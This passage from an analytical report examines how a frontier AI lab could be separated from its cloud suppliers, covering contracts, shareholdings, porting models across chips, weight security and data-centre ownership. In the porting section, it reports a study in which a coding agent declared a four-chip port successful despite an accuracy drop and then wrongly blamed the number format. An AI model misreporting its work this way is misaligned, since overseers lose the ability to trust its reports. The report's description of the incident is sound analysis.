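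A new owner that wanted to renegotiate would start from the suppliers' potential loss. If the suppliers could rent the machines to other customers at 80% of Anthropic's price, early release would cost them about $37 billion, a fifth of the $185 billion still due. Both sides would be better off with a settlement somewhat above $37 billion than with the project paying the full amount for machines it didn't want.

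The suppliers might still demand more. US courts usually expect a party injured by a breach of contract to limit its losses, for example by finding another customer. But they have often treated the minimum payment in a "take-or-pay" contract as one of two ways the buyer can perform the contract, the other being to use the service. The supplier could then demand the whole payment even if it had found another customer. Google and Amazon could also ask for something other than money, such as a licence to the project's models, so the states might remove one tie by creating another.

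If a new owner stopped paying for Anthropic's computing capacity, it would lose that capacity first. The suppliers could also sue Anthropic for the balance and stop selling Claude to customers who bring in a large share of Anthropic's revenue. The new owner would not ordinarily owe the debt, since shareholders aren't liable for a company's bills unless they have guaranteed them. But the suppliers could pursue the cash and other assets of the company it had just bought.

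Anthropic might then use bankruptcy to choose among its contracts. It could reject Amazon's and keep Google's if it paid Google any arrears and showed that it would meet future bills. Google couldn't end its contract just because Anthropic had filed for bankruptcy. Amazon could claim damages, but it would generally share the available money with other unsecured creditors. If a court set Amazon's damages at $50 billion and unsecured creditors recovered 40% of what they were owed, Amazon would receive $20 billion.

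Using bankruptcy this way works only for a company in real financial trouble. If Anthropic still had close to the roughly $250 billion it had after its listing, its creditors could expect full payment, and a court might dismiss the case as an abuse of bankruptcy. If a group of wealthy governments let its own lab default on one data centre, it would also have trouble finding suppliers for the next.

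Buying only Anthropic's assets may not spare the buyer the cost of its spending commitments. Anthropic would still have $185 billion of commitments after selling the lab, so its board would want a price that covered them. If the board accepted too little, creditors could ask a court to reverse the sale. Moving only the staff and a copy of its technology would raise the same problem, especially if Anthropic could no longer earn enough to pay its bills.

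SpaceXAI's contract is the exception. After the initial periods, a new owner could give 90 days' notice and pay about $9 billion in rent at the full rate before leaving.

### Neutralising a shareholding

An investor can give up its shares, or keep their financial value but lose any influence over the lab. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Method | What happens to the shares | Ownership ties that remain |
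|---|---|---|
| Sale | Other investors buy them | None, if the investor also gives up its notes and options |
| Redemption | The lab buys them back and cancels them | None, unless the lab pays in instalments |
| Blind trust | An independent trustee holds them | The investor still gains if the lab's value rises |
| Conversion to a financial claim | The lab replaces them with a right to payment | The investor becomes a creditor |

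A sale is the cleanest competition remedy, but selling Amazon's whole interest in Anthropic would be difficult. The shares and notes Amazon holds together represent about 3.48 billion shares, worth about $289 billion at the listing price, or almost two and a half times what Anthropic raised from the public and its suppliers in November 2026. Amazon would probably have to sell over several years, keeping an interest in the lab until it finished. Any non-voting shares it sold to outsiders would generally gain votes.

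Redemption avoids creating new voting shareholders, but it would cost more than all the cash Anthropic had after its listing, and Delaware law bars a company from buying back stock if that would impair its capital. The cost also rises with the share price, because the notes convert into a fixed number of shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculated that Amazon's claim under the notes was worth $16.6 billion more at $83 a share than at $74, the middle of the expected range. Each further rise of one dollar would add about $3.5 billion to the cost of redeeming Amazon's shares and notes together.

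If Amazon put its Anthropic shares in a blind trust, the trustee would decide how to vote and when to sell, and would tell Amazon nothing about the lab. Public officials use blind trusts so that they don't know what they own, but Amazon would know that the trust held Anthropic stock, at least until the trustee sold it, and would still profit from favouring Anthropic over other labs. Since Amazon's shares already have almost no votes, the trust would mainly take away its control over when to sell or convert them. A blind trust would be more useful for an investor with voting shares or a board seat, or as a temporary measure during a long sale.

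Converting Amazon's stake into a financial claim could suit a joint project best, because the states could take over without paying the full price at once. Amazon would exchange its shares and notes for payments over, say, 15 years, with no vote, board seat or access to confidential information. If the payments rose with the lab's revenue, Amazon would still benefit from faster commercial growth. A fixed sum would remove that incentive but make Amazon a large creditor. The agreement would therefore have to stop Amazon from demanding early repayment, seizing the weights or deducting the debt from money it owed the lab. Amazon would want a higher return for accepting such weak rights.

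None of the four methods changes Amazon's computing contract, Amazon's marketplace or Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models. A project that can deal with only one tie at first would usually do better to start with the licence or the computing contract.

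## Can a lab move its models and research to another company's machines?

A lab that leaves a cloud company has to move its weights, its data and logs, and the software its engineers have tuned to particular chips. It also needs somewhere else to train and serve its models. Copying the weights takes minutes and copying the data takes weeks or months, but the lab may wait years for enough chips and power. The wait for capacity therefore usually determines how long the move takes, though software can also delay a lab that has only ever used one company's chips.

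### Copying the weights and the data

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) at two bytes per weight. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second would transfer it in 160 seconds. To move an unfinished training run, the lab must also copy the running averages that determine how much each weight changes at the next step. These might bring the total to 14 terabytes, which would still take less than 20 minutes.

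A large lab might also have 100 petabytes of data, 50,000 times the size of the weights. The same link would need about 93 days to carry it. Ten links would cut that to a little over nine days, and the lab could shorten the transfer further by leaving behind public web pages that it can collect again. Cloud companies often charge for data that leaves their systems, but at five cents a gigabyte the whole transfer would cost $5 million, very little for a company that spends billions on computing. Logs of past experiments deserve priority, because without them researchers would have to repeat work, including tests of the many ideas that failed.

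### Waiting for chips and power

In April 2026, Anthropic expected a new agreement with Amazon to provide nearly one gigawatt of capacity by the end of the year. Amazon had strong reason to hurry and had presumably started building much of the capacity before the announcement. Even at that rate, one supplier would need more than three years to deliver five gigawatts.

Anthropic's total capacity is growing faster because it buys from many suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint*, puts it at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. A lab that grows this quickly can reduce its dependence on one host by placing new orders elsewhere. Replacing two gigawatts, for example, would use up about five months of the growth planned for 2027, but customers already want more than Anthropic can supply.

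Some of the planned capacity may also arrive late or not at all. According to a November 2026 note by Nick Patience, Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda missed a lease deadline. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale, another small provider, depends on financing that nobody has yet found. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. SpaceX could take back its machines in spring 2027, well before most of this capacity exists.

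A lab has fewer options if it wants to use the same chips in another company's data centre. Amazon is testing Trainium in data centres it doesn't operate, but doesn't plan to offer complete systems there until late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026). Until then, a lab that moves out of Amazon's data centres has to switch to other chips.

### What ties software to a chip

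Researchers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX. A compiler then translates their code into instructions for a particular chip, and each compiler has its own restrictions. *DIFFLET* (2026) describes a workflow for Trainium2 that compiles a program in advance for fixed input sizes and number formats. If an input has a different size, engineers have to pad it with blanks or compile another version. A program that compiles as it runs can accept changing sizes, but it may stop to recompile so often that it becomes far too slow.

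For the most demanding operations, engineers write kernels, small programs that control how a chip moves data and calculates. *NeuronMLP* (2025) tested improved kernels for part of a compressed language model on Trainium. The new kernels cut the operation's time from 37 to 28 milliseconds and raised the share of the chip's peak speed in use from 65% to 85%. A lab that moved without good kernels could therefore need many more chips for the same work. It would also have to keep writing kernels, because new model designs, number formats and chip versions require new ones, as *JAXBench* (2026) points out.

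Number formats affect speed and results. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The shorter numbers are less precise, and chips can also differ in how they round and the order in which they add. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but they make it hard to tell a rounding effect from a real mistake.

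The memory on each chip determines how many chips have to share a model. That TPU has 192 gigabytes, Trainium3 has 144 and Trainium2 has 96. The 2 terabytes of weights alone would need at least 11 of the TPUs, 14 Trainium3 chips or 21 Trainium2 chips. Engineers moving a model from 11 TPUs to 21 Trainium2 chips would have to divide it again and then retune the traffic between chips.

The network matters most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results at every step. Engineers arrange the work to suit the speed and layout of the connections. Google has software for running a job across several large groups of TPUs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, identified this software, along with the TPU compiler and the program that runs compiled code, as important parts that Google had not made public. A carved-out Google DeepMind would have to license all three, along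 with other private tools.

### How hard is porting in practice?

*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of moving from GPUs to TPUs. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ten published research projects written for Nvidia GPUs and asked it to make each one run on a Google TPU. They checked its results against runs of the original code on a GPU.

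Eight of the ten projects kept their main result. The median project took the agent less than two hours and about $10 of model usage, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average. The TPU runs took from a third to 2.6 times as long as the GPU runs. In a separate comparison, one project used TorchTPU, newer software that runs PyTorch on TPUs, and trained 1.86 times as fast as on the GPU at 25% lower cost.

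The failures are more worrying for a frontier lab. Of the agent's 70 attempts, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. In one case, the agent moved a project to four TPU chips and reported success, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. The original program limited the size of each correction to the model after combining all 32 examples in a batch. On the TPUs, each chip seems to have limited the correction from its own eight examples before the chips combined them, which changed how the model learned. When the researchers asked about the drop, the agent blamed the TPU's number format, but a one-chip run with the same format had matched the GPU.

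Every project in the study could run on a single chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of what a trillion-parameter model needs for its weights. So the study doesn't show how long a frontier lab would take. A frontier lab has better engineers and knows its own code, but it has far more code and many more chips that must work together. A silent error like the four-chip one could waste weeks of a large training run before anyone noticed.

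Studies of individual kernels also suggest that code can move between chips fairly easily but often loses speed. Triton is a language for writing kernels that can run on several makers' chips. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that engineers moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA, Meta's own accelerator, and 11 worked well enough without changes. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes a kernel that runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. A generic version reached 19.7% of the speed of the best existing kernel, and redesign and tuning raised that to 105.9%.

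AI agents can do a growing share of this tuning. Google used a group of agents to move its models between two of its programming frameworks six to eight times faster than people could, according to earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite. The agents may need more help with less familiar chips. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tested 110 basic operations on six kinds of hardware and used the term "agentic portability tax" for the extra time or model usage an agent needs on a chip that Nvidia didn't make. For a large lab, that extra time or usage would be small compared with the machine time needed to test the results at full scale.

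Trainium was long a poor choice for research training, because researchers keep changing their models and need software that supports many kinds of operations. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, report that it now runs ordinary PyTorch code and that they liked using it, despite several bugs. They still consider its software nowhere near as mature as CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

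### Anthropic's pool and OpenAI's second cloud

Anthropic is the best existing test of whether a lab can spread its work over different chips. It wrote in its prospectus, quoted by Rijo, that it manages Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia and AMD GPUs "as a single, fungible pool". The software that assigns work to these chips took "years of significant investment to build", according to Forlini. A lab that started this work only when it wanted to leave its host would have to do much of it under pressure.

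The claim is credible for serving models. Chen and Patel confirm that Anthropic answers customers' requests on Trainium2 and Trainium3. It also uses them for rollouts, in which a model attempts tasks so that Anthropic can train it on the results. But the chips are not fully interchangeable. In another 2026 announcement, Anthropic said its mix of hardware lets it match each workload to the chips that suit it best.

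Anthropic has also had trouble getting the same results from different chips. Three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and two of them affected only TPUs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One, a TPU compiler error, affected a small Claude model for almost two weeks. The episode is more than a year old, and Anthropic promised better tests afterwards, but it suggests that even an experienced lab can take weeks to find a fault that occurs on only one kind of chip.

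OpenAI has shown that a lab can add a second cloud for its customers fairly quickly. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, for less than six months and had grown faster there than any other provider's. That means they arrived in June or later, probably a couple of months after Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in April.

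This is weaker evidence about moving away from Microsoft, because OpenAI added Amazon without leaving Azure. The announcement also doesn't specify which chips Amazon uses. If they are Nvidia GPUs, OpenAI may have had to change little of its low-level code. Even the prospect of a move can lower a lab's costs. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI saved about 30% on its computing before it used any TPUs, because its suppliers knew it could switch.

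Outsiders can't check how much of each lab's training could move, or how quickly. Neither lab has said in its announcements which chips trained its largest models, how much slower training would be on other chips, or whether it has ever restarted a large training run at a different cloud company. A competition authority or a group of states could ask a lab to train a medium-sized model on two kinds of chip and compare the results, time and cost.

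### Who can reach the weights?

Encryption can protect weights while they are stored or being sent, but a chip usually has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. The host's administrators control the software that the lab's programs run on, and its technicians can open the servers. The host may have strict rules against looking at the weights, but the lab has to trust it to enforce them. Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for its own data centres, would not entirely remove this problem, because outside partners will run the buildings, according to Forlini.

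Confidential computing reduces how much a lab must trust the company hosting its work. The processor encrypts a protected area of memory and stops the rest of the machine and the host's administrators from reading it. It also signs a record of the software it has loaded. The lab keeps the key to its encrypted data on a separate system and releases it only if the record matches software the lab has approved. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs support confidential computing.

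The protection has limits, especially against a host that owns the building. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secrets from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors by attaching cheap devices to the memory. A host can also switch the machines off and see how many chips the lab is using and for how long, which may reveal that a large training run has begun. If the host also designed the chip, as Amazon did with Trainium and Google with the TPU, the lab has to trust the same company for the signed record.

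Model weights are most exposed to theft during a move, because two hosts have them at once and the lab has to open a fast link between them. A lab can normally make theft harder by limiting the speed of outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy 2 terabytes, but the migration link could carry the same file in under three minutes. The lab should therefore restrict that link to particular machines, require two people to approve each transfer, and close the link afterwards.

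Someone also has to keep track of the copies. If a lab served the trillion-parameter model on 100,000 Trainium3 chips, using 14 chips per copy, about 7,000 copies would be in memory. Those copies disappear when the machines restart, so recording every stored copy, giving each host its own encryption keys, and logging each time a machine receives a key is more practical than counting the copies in memory. When the lab leaves a host, it can stop issuing keys there and check that the host's machines no longer request them. The log would miss any copy made outside the approved system. Whether the former host may lawfully keep a copy depends on its licence.

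### A realistic order for the move

The table gives one possible order for the stages, which would overlap. A lab that already uses several clouds could skip much of the early work.

| Stage | What the lab does | What the former host must keep supplying |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Lists its copies, reserves capacity and tests small models on the new chips | All existing capacity, and help with its chips and software |
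| Serving | Sends a few customer requests to the new machines, then more | Enough machines to take the requests back |
| Data and research | Copies data and logs, then moves smaller experiments | Storage and fast connections |
| Large training runs | Starts its next major model on the new machines | Capacity to finish the current run |
| Closing | Withdraws keys and removes the remaining copies | Access for auditors |

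A lab can move the models it runs for customers before it moves most training, because a finished model changes much less than researchers' experiments do. If the model gives poor answers on the new machines, the lab can send customers' requests back to the old ones within minutes. A large training run is harder to move halfway through, since a small difference between chips could affect everything the model learns afterwards. The lab would usually do better to finish the run on the original machines, even if that delays the separation by several months.

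A joint international project could have its own copy of the weights on the first day, but it couldn't become the only holder until the last stage. To end the former host's access sooner, the states would have to stop serving customers from its machines and lose that revenue.

The lab would also have to pay for some capacity twice. If it spent $2 billion a month on computing, about what Anthropic averaged in early 2026, and duplicated a quarter of its machines for six months, the overlap would cost $3 billion. Duplicating less would save money but leave the lab fewer machines to fall back on if something went wrong.

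A frontier lab would need transitional services well beyond the payroll and office networks that a former parent often supplies. The former host would have to provide accelerators at an agreed price, keep the lab's place in the queue for repairs, and fix faults in its compilers. It might also have to license proprietary software and keep selling the lab's models while customers opened accounts elsewhere. Since the host may be a competitor, the agreement would need to limit what its engineers could learn from giving this help.

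A fixed end date for the former host's duty to supply computing would be risky for the lab. If the new data centre opened a year late, the host could demand almost any price for another year. The lab would be safer if the duty ended only once the replacement capacity was running and had passed agreed tests. The host would want some limit on that duty, because it couldn't promise the same machines to anyone else in the meantime.

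## Who owns the data centres and chips, and who would keep them?

A lab that can't quickly find capacity elsewhere will want to stay in the data centres it already uses. Whether it can stay depends on who owns them, and a large AI site often has several owners. One company may own the land, another the building and another the chips, while banks and investment funds have claims on each.

### What a gigawatt consists of

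A data centre needs land and a grid connection, meaning the lines and substations that bring in hundreds of megawatts. The electricity comes from a utility or an on-site plant, usually under a separate contract. The building contains the accelerators, the network that links them, and the cooling and backup equipment. A fairly small staff runs the site. Anthropic expected about 800 permanent jobs from a $50 billion building programme with Fluidstack, which develops and runs computing sites.

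According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a gigawatt of server capacity typically costs $44 billion to build, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for land, construction, and power and cooling equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives estimates of about $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia's estimate was probably based on later, more expensive chips.

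In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. Power accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that at the model's assumed electricity price and rate of use. Hardware costs so much per year because it has a short life. The yearly total would be about $13 billion if the hardware lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

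Hardware therefore makes up a smaller share of a site's value as the site ages. If the owner writes off $30 billion of hardware evenly over five years, the hardware is worth $12 billion after three. A buyer at that point would pay more for the building and its power than for the chips.

The table shows who usually holds each part and how long it might take to replace. The times for staff and loans are rough judgements.

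| Part | Usual holder | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Developer or cloud company; the utility owns the lines | Often several years |
| Power supply | Utility or owner of an on-site plant | Months to years |
| Building and cooling | Developer, project company or cloud company | From about seven months |
| Accelerators | Cloud company or leasing vehicle | 12 to 18 months from order |
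| Network inside the site | Usually the owner of the accelerators | About the same as the accelerators |
| Operating staff | Cloud company or contractor | Months |
| Loans | Banks, insurers and investment funds | Months, if lenders agree |

Companies can put up the buildings quickly. Amazon began work on its campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, in September 2024 and had seven of 30 planned buildings running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Quartz (2026) reports that xAI aimed to bring Colossus 2, its second data centre in Memphis, to gigawatt scale in 12 months. Epoch AI normally assumes that fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks takes 150 days after the roof is finished.

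These times don't include finding land and arranging power. According to *Crusoe Energy Systems*, the energy company Lancium has owned the site of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, since 2020, five years before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate. *Oracle/OpenAI Abilene, TX*, an entry in DC Hub's commercial database, gives the site's "time to power" as 59.5 months. That may be only a rough estimate, but it is much closer to the real wait for a new site than the construction time is.

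Problems with power supply can also delay a project that already has a tenant. In *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, Wheatley (2026) reports that energy delays prompted the notice, a formal claim that events outside a company's control have affected a contract.

According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and tries to secure buildings first and choose the chips later. A lab negotiating a separation could also give priority to buildings. Chips are the largest cost, but a lab with money can order more of them. Replacing a building that already has several hundred megawatts of power would be much harder.

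### Who holds what at five sites

| Site or arrangement | Land and buildings | Chips | Operator | Main source of money | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene | Lancium; a joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle | Crusoe for the site, Oracle for the machines | JPMorgan, the joint venture's investors and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Microsoft Fairwater | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft's general funds | Microsoft and OpenAI |
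| Project Rainier, New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Probably Amazon's general funds | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1 and 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX and its lenders | Anthropic and SpaceX |
| Broadcom equipment leases | Project companies | Special purpose vehicles | Fluidstack, at some sites | Investment funds and banks | Anthropic |

**Abilene.** OpenAI seems to own almost nothing at the campus it uses in Abilene. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, is building it in a joint venture with two investors, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. The technology writer M.G. Siegler explains that Oracle has a 15-year lease and pays for the Nvidia chips, which it rents to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's IT power, the electricity for its computing equipment, at 824 megawatts and its capital cost at $31.2 billion.

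JPMorgan is the main known lender for the buildings. For the first phase, it arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan alongside a $3.4 billion joint venture, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). Bisnow reports that the partners then raised $11.6 billion of debt and equity for the second phase. About $7 billion of that was another JPMorgan loan, which Commercial Observer reported in *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development*.

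If OpenAI left Abilene, it could take its weights and data. Oracle would keep the chips but still owe rent to the joint venture, so it would look for another customer and might well find one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft would rent the Texas site that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped.

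OpenAI would have a stronger position at a site it leased itself. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes such a lease. A buyer of OpenAI's shares would normally get that lease too, but at Abilene the buyer would get only OpenAI's rental agreement with Oracle.

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a group of very large AI data centres, including one in Wisconsin and one near Atlanta. Microsoft said in 2025 that both OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams would use them. Epoch AI forecast that one Fairwater site would start operating in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027. Microsoft controls the machines, and OpenAI has no known right to buy them. The share of Fairwater that OpenAI uses is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could take over whole buildings or would have to share them with Microsoft.

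Amazon built Project Rainier, a group of Trainium data centres, for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the Indiana campus has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and cost $39.3 billion, and that it will reach 1,925 megawatts in early 2028. Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses there, so Anthropic would leave with no equipment. But the site would be one of the simplest to transfer, because Anthropic would have to negotiate with only one seller and no other user would need to move out.

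Anthropic rents GPUs at both of SpaceX's Colossus data centres, which together have more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. SpaceX owns the GPUs, according to Forlini, so Anthropic would keep none of them after a separation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the second site at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives 1,246 megawatts and ranks it first.

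Musk has also reserved the right, in a public post, to take back the computing if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. The post may not change the contract, and SpaceX will soon be able to end the agreements on 90 days' notice anyway. But SpaceX runs the machines, so it could switch them off before any legal dispute was resolved.

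**Broadcom equipment.** Anthropic has a firmer claim to the TPUs it leases through Broadcom's financing arrangements. A special purpose vehicle owns the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips), and Anthropic can use them for five years if it keeps paying. It could keep using them after a separation from Google or Amazon, but it would still have the lease and a debt, and would need a building to put the racks in.

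Fluidstack provides some of those buildings. Lockwood thinks, with some uncertainty, that other companies build the data centres and Fluidstack installs and operates the chips, network and storage. Anthropic can therefore run its models there without owning land or managing the hardware. To operate the sites itself, Anthropic would have to hire Fluidstack's staff or train its own.

### What the lenders could claim

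Lenders to a data centre usually take its assets as collateral, which they can claim if the borrower doesn't pay. Their contracts commonly restrict selling the collateral or changing the tenant. So even if a cloud company and a lab agreed on a transfer, they might still need the lender's consent.

The first Broadcom financing shows how these claims work for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Senior investors are providing $30 billion with support from Broadcom. Junior investors, who are repaid last, are providing the other $4.5 billion without that support. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the senior debt.

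If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The senior investors would receive that $15 billion, Broadcom would have to pay them the other $15 billion they were owed, and the junior investors would get nothing.

Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found that Broadcom had reported a maximum exposure of $29 billion, but that no filing gave a resale value for the racks. Used TPUs might sell for very little, because few companies have the software to run them at this scale. Some missed payments could make much of Anthropic's remaining rent due immediately, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic had already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's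 benefit in April 2026.

The buildings have their own lenders. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic. The loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, or three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of the typical cost of a site without its hardware. If the rent stopped, the lenders would have a claim on most of the buildings' value.

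At Lake Mariner, one of the five, the developer TeraWulf is responsible for finishing the buildings. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease that it can extend by up to ten years. Google has promised to protect the lenders if Fluidstack defaults, and in return it received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. If there is a default, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay towards TeraWulf's debt to end it.

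If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, and Fluidstack couldn't pay TeraWulf, Google could therefore become the tenant of a building meant for Anthropic and decide who used it. A plan to separate Anthropic from Google would have to find another guarantor or leave Google with this right. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that Google's guarantees of this kind grew from $6.5 billion to as much as $44 billion in nine months, though they may not all be for Anthropic.

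Anthropic also leases some sites more directly. Cape Fear Advisors mentions a 20-year lease with TeraWulf in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth about $19 billion. A lab with such a lease should ask the landlord's lenders for a non-disturbance agreement, a promise to leave the tenant in place if they take over the building. Otherwise the lab could face eviction if its landlord defaulted, even if it had paid its rent on time.

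Power contracts also create long obligations. Global Data Center Hub found that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with no limit on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchases. If Anthropic took over a site with a 20-year power contract, it might replace the chips three or four times before the contract ended. The owner of a new gas plant would have few other customers at that location, so it would want proof that Anthropic's new owner could pay for the whole term.

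### Four outcomes for the infrastructure

After a separation, the cloud company could keep the sites and rent them to the lab. The parties could instead transfer dedicated sites to the lab, put them in a jointly owned company, or have a public body buy or lease them.

| Outcome | Continuity for the lab | Other cloud customers | Lenders | Who could switch the lab off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company keeps the site | High while the contract lasts | Little change | Keep their existing rights | The cloud company |
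| Dedicated site passes to the lab | High if staff and software come too | Lose possible spare capacity | Must agree or receive repayment | Utility, or lenders after a default |
| Jointly owned company holds the site | High with a long lease | Depends on who has first use | Must accept the new borrower | Whoever controls the company or operates the site |
| Public body buys or leases the site | Depends on budgets and politics | Could lose capacity | Receive repayment or a public payer | The public body or its operator |

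Renting from the cloud company would be the quickest change to arrange, because the machines would stay where they are and the same people would run them. The contract could require a year's notice before any cut in supply and let an arbitrator settle disputes. But the cloud company's staff could still cut off the lab within minutes, and a later award of damages wouldn't restore the lost training time. A joint international project would find that risk harder to accept than a competition authority would.

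If a dedicated site passed to the lab, the price would depend heavily on the site's age. New Carlisle cost about $39 billion, of which about $27 billion was for hardware if Epoch AI's usual split applies. If Amazon wrote the hardware off evenly over five years, the hardware would be worth about $16 billion after two. The whole site would then be worth about $28 billion, assuming the rest kept its value. Anthropic has enough cash to pay that, but Amazon might ask for more because a new site would take years to develop.

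After buying New Carlisle, Anthropic would still depend on Amazon for Trainium spare parts, software fixes and, eventually, replacement chips. But Amazon couldn't stop the existing machines as easily as it could under a rental contract, especially if Anthropic had its own operators and a stock of parts. The sale would affect Amazon's other customers only indirectly, since Amazon could no longer give them New Carlisle's capacity if Anthropic's demand fell.

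A jointly owned company could keep any one party from controlling the site. Theseus Infrastructure, a new platform, has a similar structure. According to Macquarie (2026), funds managed by the Australian investment group Macquarie will own it with Singapore's state investor, GIC. They will provide most of the equity for data centres that they lease to Anthropic long term. A state investor and private funds can therefore own a lab's buildings without a cloud company among the owners. However, Theseus is developing new sites, so it doesn't show how Amazon or Microsoft would hand over existing ones.

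If the lab, the cloud company and a group of states each held a third of the company that owned the data centres, the cloud company and the states could outvote the lab and suspend its supply of computing power. The owners' agreement could require all three to approve a shutdown, except in a fire or other immediate danger. It would also need to specify who appoints the operator, because an operator can switch off machines without waiting for a vote.

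A public body could buy a gigawatt of computing capacity for about $40 billion, or lease it and pay the owner's yearly costs plus a profit. Lenders might welcome a wealthy government as the new payer. The public body could also replace Google's guarantees without buying the buildings, which would cost little at first but could leave taxpayers with a large bill later. The lab would be exposed to political decisions instead of commercial ones, and a new government could cut the budget or give the machines to another public programme. Government control may be the aim of a joint project, but the lab's staff and customers would want to know who could use that control and on what grounds.

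### A site with the lab and other customers

Suppose a cloud campus has five buildings with 200 megawatts of IT power each. The lab uses all of buildings A and B and 80 megawatts in C. Banks, hospitals and other cloud customers use the rest of C and all of D and E. One substation supplies the whole campus.

At $44 billion per gigawatt, each building cost $8.8 billion: $6 billion for hardware and $2.8 billion for everything else. The cloud company could transfer A and B for up to $17.6 billion, depending on their age. That would give the lab 400 of the 480 megawatts it uses. To take over C, the lab would have to displace customers using 120 megawatts, and new capacity for them would cost about $5.3 billion. Replacing the lab's own 80 megawatts would cost $3.5 billion, so the lab should probably rent its part of C until it can move out.

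The shared substation could be a bigger problem. Suppose a fault cuts the campus's supply to 700 megawatts. If every building took an equal cut, A and B would share 280 megawatts. If the cloud company ran the substation and kept C, D and E at full power, A and B would share only 100. The lab would own its buildings and chips but could still lose three-quarters of their power. A separate company could own the substation and divide any shortage by a fixed rule, perhaps with priority for customers such as hospitals.

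The lenders would also have to agree. If the cloud company had borrowed $6 billion against all five buildings, excluding their chips, the loan would equal 43% of the buildings' $14 billion cost. Selling A and B would reduce the collateral to $8.4 billion and raise the loan to 71% of that. The cloud company would have to repay $2.4 billion to bring the loan back to 43%. It could use the sale proceeds, but the lenders might also charge a fee or ask for higher interest.

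Under this split, the lab would own A and B and remain a tenant in C, which combines two of the outcomes in the table. The other customers would not have to move. But the cloud company would keep some power over the lab until the lab left C, so a joint project would have reason to move its most important work out of C first.

### Is a cloud network indivisible?

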